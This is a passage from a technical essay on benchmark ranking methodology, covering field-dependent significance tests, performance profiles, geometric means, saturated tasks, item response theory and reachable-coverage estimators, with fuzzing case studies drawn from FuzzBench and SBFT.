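### Significance tests that depend on the field

The Nemenyi test compares average ranks, so its result for two entrants also depends on the other entrants. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, by Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, shows this with seven real classifiers on 54 data sets. It compares two of them, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, in groups of different sizes.

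| Other classifiers in the field | Possible fields | Fields with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |

The accuracies of the two classifiers were the same throughout. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives p = 0.0002 whatever the field.

Extra entrants can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 data sets, B was better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three other algorithms were far better than both. A simple sign test, which counts how often B beats A, detected the difference 94% of the time. The test based on average ranks detected it 4.6% of the time. The three strong algorithms take the top three places on nearly every data set, so they leave the gap between A's and B's average ranks unchanged. But the rank test's formula gives a larger standard error as entrants are added, so the test requires a gap √5 times as large with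 five entrants as with two.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing pairs with the Wilcoxon test or the sign test, corrected for the number of pairs tested. The correction still depends on the number of entrants, but not on their results. These tests can detect a difference between two entrants, but they don't by themselves rank all the entrants.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile measures each entrant's time against the fastest time on each task, so removing the fastest entrant changes the other profiles. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, noticed this effect while comparing three solvers on 207 least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of the problems and diag on 34%. The third solver, mi35, had the fewest wins, and its profile lay below the other two for every time limit up to five times the fastest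 time, so it looked like the worst of the three. When they redrew the profiles without ma97, mi35 did better than diag for limits up to ten times the faster solver's time.

They explain the reversal with invented times for three solvers on five problems. The last two columns divide the times of B and C by the fastest time on each problem.

| Problem | Times of A, B and C | B and C ÷ fastest, with A | B and C ÷ fastest, without A |
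|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1.2 and 2 | 1.2 and 2 | 1 and 1.67 |
| 3 | 1, 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | 1, 5 and 20 | 5 and 20 | 1 and 4 |
| 5 | 2, 5 and 20 | 2.5 and 10 | 1 and 4 |

Within twice the fastest time, C solves three problems and B solves two. AlgoPerf's score, applied to these times with its limit of four times the fastest, puts C narrowly ahead of B, 0.467 to 0.453. Without A, B leads by 0.90 to 0.56. B is four times as fast as C on problems 4 and 5, but A is so fast on them that B gets no credit for problem 4 and only half credit for problem 5.

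To fix this, Gould and Scott propose drawing a series of profiles, removing the best solver each time until only two remain. This correctly shows B as the second-best solver here. But the ranking still depends on which solvers are included, because the first profile compares all of them. In the earlier example with average normalized scores, the same procedure would put A first and then compare B with C, so A would still finish above B only because C took part.

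Dahl and colleagues, who designed AlgoPerf, write that profiles "will change as submissions are added or removed from the comparison set." In the first competition, for example, an entrant got credit for a task only if its time was at most four times the fastest, both on the task and on a modified version of it. CASPR Adaptive, which came eighth overall, was so fast on the molecule task and its modified version that most of its rivals missed this cutoff. In all, eight of the 11 entrants got no credit for the task.

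Schedule-Free AdamW, one of the eight, finished second overall. The table shows its score and the winner's, recalculated from the times that Kasimbeg and colleagues published.

| Field | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 entrants | 0.781 | 0.707 |
| Without CASPR Adaptive | 0.801 | 0.807 |

The second row is practically a tie, since the published times are rounded to two decimals. But Shampoo's clear lead in the first row depends on including an entrant that finished far behind both. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the four-times rule may become redundant if future competitions set tighter time budgets.

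Most newcomers would not have changed the other entrants' scores. For example, Kasimbeg and colleagues added the winner under the competition's other set of rules to this field. It would have come eighth with a score of 0.48, and every other score would have stayed the same because it was not the fastest on any task.

### The geometric mean

One way to avoid these reversals is to average with the *geometric mean*, the N-th root of the product of N results:

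G(a) = (m(a, 1) × m(a, 2) × … × m(a, N))^(1/N).

Suppose the evaluator divides every result on task t by some positive number c(t), such as the best result on the task. The product for each entrant is then divided by c(1) × c(2) × … × c(N), so each geometric mean becomes G(a)/G(c), where G(c) is the geometric mean of the divisors. The ratio between two entrants is

(G(A)/G(c)) / (G(B)/G(c)) = G(A)/G(B).

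The divisors cancel, so a newcomer that changes them can't change the ratio between A and B. The first example confirms this.

| Results used | A | B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 77.5 | 84.9 | 0.913 |
| Divided by the best without C | 0.816 | 0.894 | 0.913 |
| Divided by the best with C | 0.447 | 0.490 | 0.913 |

In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended the geometric mean for this purpose, arguing that the arithmetic mean of normalized results leads to mistaken conclusions. Dahl and colleagues also propose using the geometric mean of the best entrant's raw training times to measure progress from one AlgoPerf competition to the next.

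Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith considers a computer faster if it finishes the same work in less time. Smith's example gives the times, in seconds, that three computers take to run two programs.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
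| Program 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Geometric mean | 31.6 | 31.6 | 20 |

Computers 1 and 2 have equal geometric means, although computer 2's total time for both programs is about a ninth of computer 1's. Computer 1 is ten times faster on the first program and ten times slower on the second, so the ratios cancel, but it saves 9 seconds on the first and loses 900 on the second.

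Smith also used an example from Fleming and Wallace to argue against them. With two programs weighted by their share of the work, the processor with the longest average time of the three (38, against 28 and 32) also had the best geometric mean (23.0, against 26.4 and 30.3). Smith's rule is to add up the times first and normalize only the totals, if at all. The order of two entrants then doesn't depend on the others, because each total depends only on an entrant's own times.

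The dispute lasted for decades. Fourteen years after Smith's paper, John found that researchers were still unclear about which mean to use (*More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*). Mashey (2005) called the dispute a "war of means" in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat* and tried to settle it by treating workload analysis and comparison of relative performance as separate purposes.

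That distinction also applies to ranking randomized systems. Smith is right when the tasks are the user's actual work, in known proportions and measured in the same unit. A user who runs each program the same number of times wants computer 2 rather than computer 1. But it makes little sense to add up coverage of different programs, or to add error rates to translation scores. The geometric mean has a clear meaning there, because doubling a result has the same effect on the mean whichever task it is for. The evaluator still has to decide whether equal ratios on different tasks deserve equal weight.

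Zeros are a separate problem, because a fuzzer that finds no bugs in one program has a geometric mean of zero, however many it finds elsewhere. Evaluators can add a small constant to every result, but the choice of constant can change the order. Suppose one fuzzer finds 0, 100 and 100 bugs in three programs and another finds 10 in each. Adding 1 to every count gives geometric means of 21.7 and 11, so the first fuzzer leads. Adding 0.01 gives 4.6 and 10.0, so the second leads. If the evaluator adds the constant after dividing by the best result, the order can again depend on which other fuzzers are entered, because the same constant represents more bugs in a program with a higher best result.

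Results near zero also have a large effect on a geometric mean. On libpcap in FuzzBench's May 2024 experiment, AFL++ had 72 times the median coverage of AFLFast. In a suite of 20 tasks, this one result would lower AFLFast's geometric mean relative to AFL++'s by 19%. One task out of 20 can lower an average of normalized scores by at most 5 points.

### Frozen references and absolute ranks

Another remedy is to divide by reference values that new entrants can't change. If the evaluator in the first example kept using the best results from before C entered, 100 and 90, B would stay ahead of A, 0.90 to 0.83. C would now score 1.69 and come first, because its result on task 2 is 3.3 times the reference. Capping each score at 1 would return C to 0.525 but would give no credit for beating the old best.

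Freezing the reference values keeps the order of A and B stable, but it doesn't show that the order is right. If the evaluator had frozen them after C entered, A would permanently rank above B. The evaluator therefore needs a separate justification for the reference values, such as matching the performance users need.

Jing and Liu propose *absolute ranking*, which scores an optimizer by the share of random points in the search space that would do at least as well. This share depends only on the optimizer's result and the function, not on the other entrants. The evaluator can calculate it exactly for a simple function and estimate it by sampling for others. Jing and Liu suggest that whoever publishes a benchmark should do this once for everyone.

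In a test of the method on 11 optimizers and three functions, with about a million sampled points per function, the top three were the same as by average rank, but an optimizer called BLX-GL50 fell from fourth place to eighth. It had done poorly on one function, and the size of that shortfall lowered its overall standing more than its rank on the function had.

Good optimizers beat almost every random point, so they would all score close to zero if the method sampled the whole search space. Jing and Liu therefore sampled only a region around the known best point, and chose its size to separate the 11 optimizers well. As a result, an optimizer's score can still depend on which others are compared, because a different set could lead to a different region. Even in the chosen region, two optimizers with errors of 4.9 and 32 on one function both scored 0.00. The method also needs a meaningful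 way to draw random solutions, which is easy for a mathematical function but much less obvious for training a neural network.

### Pairwise majorities and voting rules

An evaluator can also compare entrants two at a time and prefer whichever does better on more tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that adding or removing other models can't change a pair's result. In the earlier example with average ranks, A beats B on three of the five tasks whether or not C is included.

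However, majorities can form a cycle. If three systems finish in the order ABC on one task, BCA on another and CAB on a third, then A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two and C beats A on two, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such a cycle among real language models compared on three metrics. Rules based on ranks avoid cycles, but they again allow a new entrant to reverse the order of two others. In another example from the same paper, adding Llama-2 to 15 other models reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5.

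A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 shows that no voting rule avoids this choice entirely. If each task is treated as a voter who ranks three or more entrants, no rule that uses only these rankings can always produce a complete ranking, respect unanimous preferences, prevent one task from dictating the outcome and keep the order of each pair independent of the other entrants. Jing and Liu note that benchmarks can avoid this limit because they record numbers as well as orders. The geometric mean does so by using those numbers, but it assumes that ratios on different tasks are comparable. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) discusses giving up the complete ranking instead, leaving some pairs of optimizers unranked.

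Some voting rules produce fewer reversals than others. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured this on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests whose leaderboards had 30 and 22 systems. They started with two systems chosen at random, added the others one at a time and counted how often a new system changed the ranking of those already there. The table gives each rule's average over 50 repetitions and the number of ties it left on GLUE.

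| Rule | What it ranks by | Changes, GLUE | Changes, SuperGLUE | Ties, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Average score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten by majority, minus rivals lost to | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Minimax | Size of the worst defeat | 2.9 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Plurality | Number of tasks won | 5.3 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Borda | Average rank | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | 9.1 | 4.2 | 0 |

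Average rank, called the Borda count in voting theory, is among the least stable rules. Rankings under Copeland's rule change about a third as often on GLUE, and the rule still separates most systems. Minimax rankings change about as rarely as Copeland's but contain so many ties that they barely order the systems. On SuperGLUE, no system beat every other by majority, so a rule that requires such a winner would have produced no winner.

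Under the arithmetic mean, adding a system never changes the order of two others, because Rofin and colleagues averaged the published scores directly, without dividing by the best score. But this averages different kinds of measurement as if they shared a scale. The counts also come from adding real systems in random order, and someone who chose a newcomer to change the ranking could do so more often.

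### When the field should matter

One argument for relative scores is that the added entrant is not irrelevant. In the first example, C's 300 on task 2 shows that A's 60 and B's 90 are both far below what is possible. An evaluator who wants to know how close each entrant comes to the best available result can reasonably give B's lead less weight. Rofin and colleagues also doubt that independence is always a realistic requirement, because it does not account for entrants that are near-perfect substitutes for one another.

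Competition organizers may also want to judge only the entrants they have. They must award a prize under rules that everyone accepted beforehand, and nobody needs the scores to hold for a different set of entrants. Dahl and colleagues defend AlgoPerf's scores this way, as relative comparisons within one set of submissions.

This defence works only if the user can choose any entrant. Gould and Scott point out that a user may not have access to the best solver and may need to know which is second best. For someone who can't run C, the choice on task 2 is still between 60 and 90. That user needs to compare A and B alone, which is possible only if the evaluator publishes the results on each task. Dahl and colleagues recommend that anyone using their benchmark report the raw training times alongside the scores.

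## Tasks of unequal difficulty and tasks with no known total

Most benchmark suites include some tasks that every system nearly finishes and some that none can do. These tasks affect average scores and average ranks differently.

On a *saturated task*, all entrants reach nearly the same result. The JSON library jsoncpp is nearly saturated in FuzzBench's report of 22 May 2024.

| Fuzzer | Trials | Median coverage | Share of highest median | Rank |
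|---|---|---|---|---|
| libFuzzer | 20 | 525 | 100% | 1 |
| Centipede | 20 | 521.5 | 99.3% | 2 |
| AFL++ | 17 | 520 | 99.0% | 3 |
| AFL | 3 | 518 | 98.7% | 4 |
| LibAFL | 20 | 517 | 98.5% | 5 |
| AFLFast | 2 | 517 | 98.5% | 5 |

On jsoncpp, LibAFL reaches more than 98% of the best score but ties for last place. Over all 23 tasks, AFL++'s ranks add up to 47 and LibAFL's to 52, and jsoncpp accounts for two of the five places between them. In the average normalized score, jsoncpp gives AFL++ an advantage over LibAFL of only 0.02 points.

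The difference on jsoncpp is tiny but not due to chance, since the worst of libFuzzer's 20 trials reached 524 and the best of LibAFL's reached 519. On openssl, where the medians are also close, the two fuzzers' results overlap almost completely, so their order is less certain.

On four tasks in this report (jsoncpp, libjpeg-turbo, libpng and openssl), every median is within 2% of the best. AFL++ beat LibAFL on all four. The table shows how leaving these four out changes the average ranks of the three leading fuzzers on the 20 tasks they all completed.

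| Tasks | LibAFL | AFL++ | libFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1.900 | 1.725 | 2.375 |
| Without the four nearly saturated tasks | 1.625 | 1.750 | 2.625 |

LibAFL moves into first place. A stricter cutoff of 1% keeps jsoncpp in, but LibAFL still leads, by 1.71 to 1.76. An evaluator who chose the cutoff after seeing these figures could pick the winner.

### A cutoff chosen before the ranks

*AGAR* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a search procedure decides which versions to keep. The researchers compared two versions of AGAR, Base and Combo, with the existing systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 19 tasks. Each system ran three times per task with each of two language models. Before looking at the ranks, the researchers classified a task as saturated if all four systems finished within 1% of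 one another.

Five tasks met the rule. An appendix adds a sixth because its scores reached the same ceiling after 200 program evaluations. At the 100 evaluations used for the main results, however, its scores with one of the models were still about 5% apart. The paper's main averages include all 19 tasks. The table shows the effect of leaving out the five, calculated from the published scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

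| System | Average score, 19 tasks | Average score, 14 tasks | Average rank, 19 tasks | Average rank, 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGAR Combo | 0.990 | 0.987 | 1.76 | 1.43 |
| AGAR Base | 0.949 | 0.931 | 2.08 | 1.93 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.919 | 0.889 | 2.50 | 2.93 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.855 | 0.804 | 3.66 | 3.71 |

The order stays the same. The gaps between average scores widen because the saturated tasks added nearly 1 to every system's total. ShinkaEvolve's average rank gets worse because it came first on four of the five saturated tasks and tied on the other. With the second model, GLM-5.2, AGAR Combo came first on three of those four. Leaving out the saturated tasks therefore helps AGAR with one model, but the researchers can't have chosen the rule for that reason if they applied it before seeing the ranks.

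Whether results are "within 1%" also depends on the scale. One of the five tasks scores a mathematical construction against a target. The systems scored between 0.9915 and 0.9997, so the task counts as saturated. But if the evaluator measures distance from 1, the worst system is 28 times as far away as the best. Someone trying to match or beat a mathematical record may care only about that remaining distance.

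### Tasks that nobody solves

If every entrant scores zero on a task, best-observed normalization divides zero by zero, so the evaluator has to assign a value. Giving everyone 0% or 100% doesn't change the order of the entrants. The order by average rank doesn't change either, because all entrants tie on the task. The task only shrinks the differences between the averages, and giving everyone 0% also lowers the highest score anyone can reach, as the unsolved ResNet task did in AlgoPerf's 2026 results.

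This changes as soon as one entrant has a small success. The table compares four kinds of task for two entrants.

| Task | Results of A and B | Gap in normalized score | Gap in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 525 and 517 branches | 1.5 points | 1 place |
| Well within reach | 50 and 40 bugs | 20 points | 1 place |
| Barely solved | 1 and 0 bugs | 100 points | 1 place |
| Unsolved | 0 and 0 bugs | none | none |

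Normalized scores are most sensitive to tasks that are almost too hard, where a single lucky find can be worth 100 points, so an evaluator who uses them should check whether luck explains the results on barely solved tasks. Ranks are equally sensitive to every task without a tie, so an evaluator who uses them should check saturated tasks for differences too small to matter.

### How much each task should count

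Leaving out a task gives it a weight of zero and all the others equal weight. An evaluator can also choose weights in between.

Averages usually give each task equal weight, which lets the largest group of similar tasks dominate. Of AGAR's 19 tasks, ten come from programming contests, six from computer systems and machine learning, and three from mathematics, so the contest tasks carry 53% of the weight. The next table, again for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, weights the three groups equally.

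| System | Contests | Systems | Mathematics | Equal weight per task | Equal weight per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGAR Combo | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| AGAR Base | 0.909 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.965 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.850 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.946 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.748 | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.855 | 0.900 |

The order stays the same, but Combo's lead over ShinkaEvolve falls from 0.071 to 0.047, because most of the lead comes from the contests. With GLM-5.2, ShinkaEvolve has the best average on the systems tasks, so either overall average is of little use to someone who needs a tool for that kind of work. Weights per family also depend on how the evaluator groups the tasks, and each task in a family of three gets a large weight.

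The remaining option is to give more weight to tasks that separate the entrants well. Fuzzing tasks differ greatly in how well they do this. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), the report on a yearly fuzzing contest, reports scores ranging from 49 to 98 on one program and nearly equal scores on others.

"Separating well" can mean two things. In FuzzBench's May 2024 report, libFuzzer and LibAFL each had 20 trials on jsoncpp and on the database sqlite3.

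| | jsoncpp | sqlite3 |
|---|---|---|
| Better fuzzer | libFuzzer | LibAFL |
| Gap as a share of the highest median | 1.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gap between means, in standard deviations of a trial | 13 | 5 |

Weighting tasks by the size of the gap between fuzzers favours sqlite3, while weighting them by how reliably the fuzzers can be distinguished favours jsoncpp, where the difference is eight branches. Size alone is a poor guide if the trials vary widely. On botan in the 2023 contest, no fuzzer's median exceeded 68% of the best single trial, so a gap between medians there could easily be due to chance. A sensible weight should require both a difference large enough to matter and enough trials to establish it.

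### Item response theory

*Item response theory*, a method for scoring exams, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. For an entrant a and a task t with two outcomes, a common version of the model gives the probability of success as

P(a, t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(t) × (θ(a) − b(t)))).

Here θ(a) is the entrant's ability, b(t) is the task's difficulty and d(t) is its *discrimination*. An entrant whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Discrimination determines how steeply the probability of success rises with ability around that point. Entrants half a unit above and half a unit below the difficulty succeed 62% and 38% of the time when d = 1, and 82% and 18% of the time when d = 3.

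The model also shows why very easy and very hard tasks provide little information about ability. The information from one trial is d² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 0.5 and about 25 times smaller when P is 0.99 or 0.01. If all entrants always succeed on a task, or always fail, its difficulty has no finite estimate, and the task drops out of the comparison.

When all entrants have run every task once, an entrant's estimated ability depends only on the sum of d(t) over the tasks it solved. If all tasks have the same discrimination, this sum is proportional to the number of tasks solved, so the ranking matches the one by success rate. Estimating ability helps mainly when entrants have run different tasks, because it accounts for the difficulty of the tasks each entrant did not run.

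The main objection to fitted weights is that they depend on which systems are entered. The same problem arises with a simpler weighting, in which each score is the share of a fixed set of tests that a system passes, and the evaluator weights each task by the range of its scores.

| | A | B | C | Weight without C | Weight with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Task 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
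| Weighted average without C | 0.74 | 0.64 | | | |
| Weighted average with C | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.24 | | |

C's failure on task 2 increases that task's weight and puts B ahead of A, even though C sets no new best result. With equal weights, A leads B by 0.70 to 0.65 whether or not C is included.

In item response theory, a task has high discrimination if the entrants who solve it also tend to solve the others. Several near-copies of one system can therefore raise the weight of the tasks that this system does well on. If the model is exactly right, a different group of entrants would give the same difficulty and discrimination values, apart from scale and chance. But the model assumes that a single ability explains success on every task, which is doubtful for fuzzers, since libFuzzer beats LibAFL on jsoncpp and loses badly to it on sqlite3. Six fuzzers are also too few to estimate 46 values well,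 two for each of 23 tasks, however many trials each fuzzer has. An evaluator who wants such weights should fit them on a large separate group of entrants and then keep them fixed.

### When 100% means only "best so far"

A normalized score of 100% doesn't show how much every entrant missed. Suppose task 1 has 2,000 reachable branches, but half lie behind a checksum that neither A nor B gets past. Task 2 has 1,000 branches and no such obstacle.

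| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: branches covered | 1,000 | 800 |
| Task 2: branches covered | 850 | 1,000 |
| Task 1: share of best result, share of true total | 100%, 50% | 80%, 40% |
| Task 2: share of best result, share of true total | 85%, 85% | 100%, 100% |
| Average share of best result | 92.5% | 90% |
| Average share of true total | 67.5% | 70% |

On task 1, A scores 100% although it covered only half of the true total. Scoring against the true total would halve both systems' scores on that task and leave their order unchanged. But it would affect the ranking across tasks, because A's lead on task 1 would count for half as much.

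Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, explain why no general method can find the true number of reachable branches in a program. A programmer can turn any statement about how a program should behave into a branch that runs only if the statement is false. A method that could always decide whether some input reaches a branch could then prove programs correct, which is impossible in general. The number of bugs is unknown for the same reason. Benchmarks such as Magma plant known bugs to provide a total, but that total leaves out any other bugs in the program.

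Tools that analyse a program without running it can only approximate which functions are reachable. Liyanage and colleagues examined one that Google uses, on 138 programs. In most of the programs, fuzzers had already covered more functions than the tool classed as reachable. In most, fuzzers had also missed at least 30% of the functions it classed as reachable. Lack of time alone is unlikely to explain this, because coverage had not risen in 72% of projects over five months of continuous fuzzing.

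Waiting for coverage to stop rising doesn't work either. In week-long FuzzBench experiments with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, coverage showed signs of levelling off only on jsoncpp. On 22 programs, coverage followed a straight line when plotted against time on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in time added roughly the same amount of newly covered code. Such a curve looks flat on an ordinary time scale and is easy to mistake for saturation.

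### Estimating the part that everyone missed

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have seen. Their methods rely on the rarest finds. If many species were seen only once, there are probably many more that haven't been seen at all.

Let S be the number of branches covered after n inputs, f₁ the number that exactly one input covered and f₂ the number that exactly two inputs covered. The *Good–Turing estimator* puts the number of new branches per further input at about f₁/n. The *Chao2 estimator* puts the total at

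S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂).

The last fraction comes from assuming that every branch has the same small chance of being hit by an input. If inputs hit each branch λ times on average, the numbers of branches hit zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so the number hit zero times is f₁²/(2f₂). If some branches are much harder to hit than others, the true number is larger, so Chao2 estimates a lower bound.

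*Jackknife* estimators calculate how much coverage would fall without one or two of the inputs, and use this to increase the estimated total. For large n, the first-order version adds f₁ and the second-order version adds 2f₁ − f₂.

Suppose fuzzer A has covered 900 branches with 10,000 inputs, with f₁ = 60 and f₂ = 20. Fuzzer B has covered 880 with the same number of inputs, with f₁ = 160 and f₂ = 40.

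| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered so far | 900 | 880 |
| New branches per input (Good–Turing) | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Total, Chao2 | 990 | 1,200 |
| Total, first-order jackknife | 960 | 1,040 |
| Total, second-order jackknife | 1,000 | 1,160 |

A has more coverage now, but all three estimates suggest that B can reach more. The totals differ because each depends on the fuzzer, its starting inputs and the code that passes inputs to the program. Dividing each fuzzer's coverage by its own estimated total would be a mistake, because it would penalize B for being able to reach more. With the Chao2 estimates, A would score 91% and B 73%. Liyanage and colleagues propose using the estimated total itself to measure a fuzzer's effectiveness because, unlike coverage, it doesn't depend on the time budget.

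These estimators don't solve the problem in the checksum example. If a random input has a one in four billion chance of passing the checksum, 10,000 inputs will almost certainly never reach the code behind it. That code would then have no effect on f₁ or f₂, and the estimated total would be close to 1,000 instead of 2,000.

### How well the estimators work

Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators of reachable coverage with the fuzzer AFL++. They began with five programs of 173 to 570 lines, small enough for the fuzzer to cover everything reachable. The estimates were too low early in a run, and on two programs they stayed too low while the fuzzer was stuck at an obstacle. Later they were too high. Six of the seven estimators settled to within 15% of the true total on average, and the jackknife estimators did best.

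For six larger programs whose true total is unknown, the researchers compared the estimates after one day with the coverage AFL++ reached in a week. The figures count blocks of code and are averages over 30 runs.

| Program | Covered after a day | Estimated totals after a day | Covered after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
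| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |

On five of the six programs, AFL++ went past the highest of the seven estimates. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates false peaks. The estimators can agree and still be too low, as on gif2png, where all seven gave 486. Longer runs don't always bring agreement. After a week, the estimates for ffmpeg ranged from 22,685 to 75,424.

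One likely reason is that the estimators assume independent inputs with unchanging chances of reaching each branch. A fuzzer guided by coverage breaks this assumption because it builds new inputs from those that reached new code. To see whether this *adaptive bias* was the whole explanation, the researchers also drew simulated inputs at random from the frequencies that AFL++ had recorded, which removes the feedback and fixes the total. The estimates were still far off until the simulated run was within about a factor of ten of the length needed to cover everything, after which they were accurate to within 3%. Evaluators need the estimates least at that stage, because the search is nearly complete.

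Later work has not solved the problem. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) tried six mathematical models of how often fuzzers hit each part of a program. The model that fitted the data best on seven programs estimated totals no more accurately than the existing estimators. The 2026 paper describes the existing estimators' totals as often too high, while the 2023 study found them too low on large programs. Both can be true, because the error on small programs in the 2023 study changed sign during a run.

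In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2026) found a separate error in the Good–Turing estimate when testers use it as the chance that the next input reaches new code. An input that enters a new function covers many branches at once. In the example, A's 60 rare branches might all come from five inputs, and the chance that the next input finds anything new would then be closer to 5 in 10,000 than to 60 in 10,000. Lee and Böhme's estimator accounts for this grouping, and its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who stopped at a given level of risk would have wasted seven times as much time with Good–Turing as with their estimator.

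Two research plans describe checks that could show when an estimate can be trusted. Liyanage and colleagues proposed in 2025 to group the inputs into periods of different lengths, such as 15 and 60 minutes, because a reliable estimate of the total shouldn't depend on the length chosen. They also planned to generate artificial programs whose reachable code is known by construction. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, planned to run AFL++ with and without feedback and check whether the two estimates agree once f₁ has fallen to the level of f₂. An earlier thesis had suggested that adaptive bias becomes negligible at this point.

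Until such checks succeed, an estimated total is too uncertain to use as the divisor in a ranking. An evaluator can still publish f₁ and f₂ beside the coverage. A large f₁ is good evidence that the search is unfinished, though a small f₁ doesn't show that it is complete.

### Equal totals, different finds

Two fuzzers with the same coverage may have covered different code. *The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, early 2026) counted the branches that one fuzzer covered and another missed over ten trials each. On the font library HarfBuzz, the median coverage of LibAFL and AFL++ differed by only 1.4%, but LibAFL covered 180 branches that AFL++ missed, and AFL++ covered 166 that LibAFL missed. On SQLite, libFuzzer missed 1,997 branches that AFL++ covered, but covered 190 that AFL++ missed. Scores and ranks don't include this information, which a user who can run two fuzzers needs.

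The organizers of the SBFT fuzzing competition based their 2025 ranking on relative coverage. *SBFT’25 Competition Report* (2025) describes two measures. *Relcov* is the share of one fuzzer's coverage that another also reaches. It isn't symmetric. If X covers 200 edges (steps from one block of code to the next) and Y covers 100 of the same ones, X reaches all of Y's coverage but Y reaches only half of X's. *Relscore* extends this to many fuzzers and gives more credit for edges that are new and that a fuzzer finds reliably.

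The competition's call for entries, SBFT's *Fuzzing Competition*, gives a formula with the same two ingredients. For each edge, a fuzzer earns

(number of fuzzers that never found the edge) × (share of this fuzzer's trials that found it),

and its score is the sum over all edges. Suppose A, B and C each find 150 edges in every trial. All three find the same 100. A finds 50 that the others miss, and B and C share another 50. The common edges earn nothing. A earns 2 × 1 × 50 = 100, while B and C earn 1 × 1 × 50 = 50 each. If A found its 50 special edges in only two trials of ten, it would earn 20 and come last.

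This score depends on the other entrants even more directly than best-observed normalization does. If someone enters a copy of A, two fuzzers miss the edges that B and C share, so B and C rise to 100 and tie with A. The measure suits a competition meant to encourage new kinds of fuzzer. It is less suitable for choosing a single fuzzer, because code that every fuzzer reaches adds nothing to the score but may matter just as much to the user.

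### Errors in the count itself

All these comparisons assume the coverage counts are right. Holl and colleagues examined how FuzzBench reruns each fuzzer's saved inputs through its own counting tool and found possible errors at every stage.

Some programs carry information over from one input to the next. The test code for HarfBuzz, for example, makes memory requests fail at points that depend on everything the program has done so far. FuzzBench runs the inputs in order of size instead of the order the fuzzer tried them, so different requests fail and different branches run. Restarting the program for every input gave clearly different counts for the same sets of inputs.

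The counting tool also calculates how often a condition was false by subtracting the number of times it was true from the number of times the program checked it. On SQLite, two threads updated a counter at once and one update was lost, so the subtraction gave −1. The tool stored this as about 18 billion billion, so a branch could count as covered although it had never run.

A third discrepancy, in how coverage of C++ templates is counted, changed a ranking. A template is a piece of source code that can produce several versions of a function. FuzzBench counts only the highest coverage of any one version, so a fuzzer that tests every version may get no more credit than one that tests only the largest. The table shows median coverage on HarfBuzz under both ways of counting.

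| | Branches in total | LibAFL | AFL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzBench's count | 17,228 | 11,073 | 10,920 |
| All versions counted | 32,658 | 21,042.5 | 21,044 |

The correction puts AFL++ ahead by only 1.5 branches, so it effectively turns LibAFL's small lead into a tie. On the program bloaty, the order of the four fuzzers didn't change, and the best one covered only 8.3% of all branches by either count. Some of the remaining branches are surely unreachable, but that fuzzer would still get a normalized score of 100%.

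These results are preliminary and cover three of FuzzBench's 23 programs. Holl and colleagues still consider FuzzBench the right approach, because its counting tool is independent of the fuzzers it measures. Errors of this kind matter most on saturated tasks. On openssl in the May 2024 report, LibAFL ranked third because its median was three branches below the best. A counting error of three branches could have moved it to a tie for first but would have changed its normalized score by only 0.05 points.

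## How far to trust the final ranking

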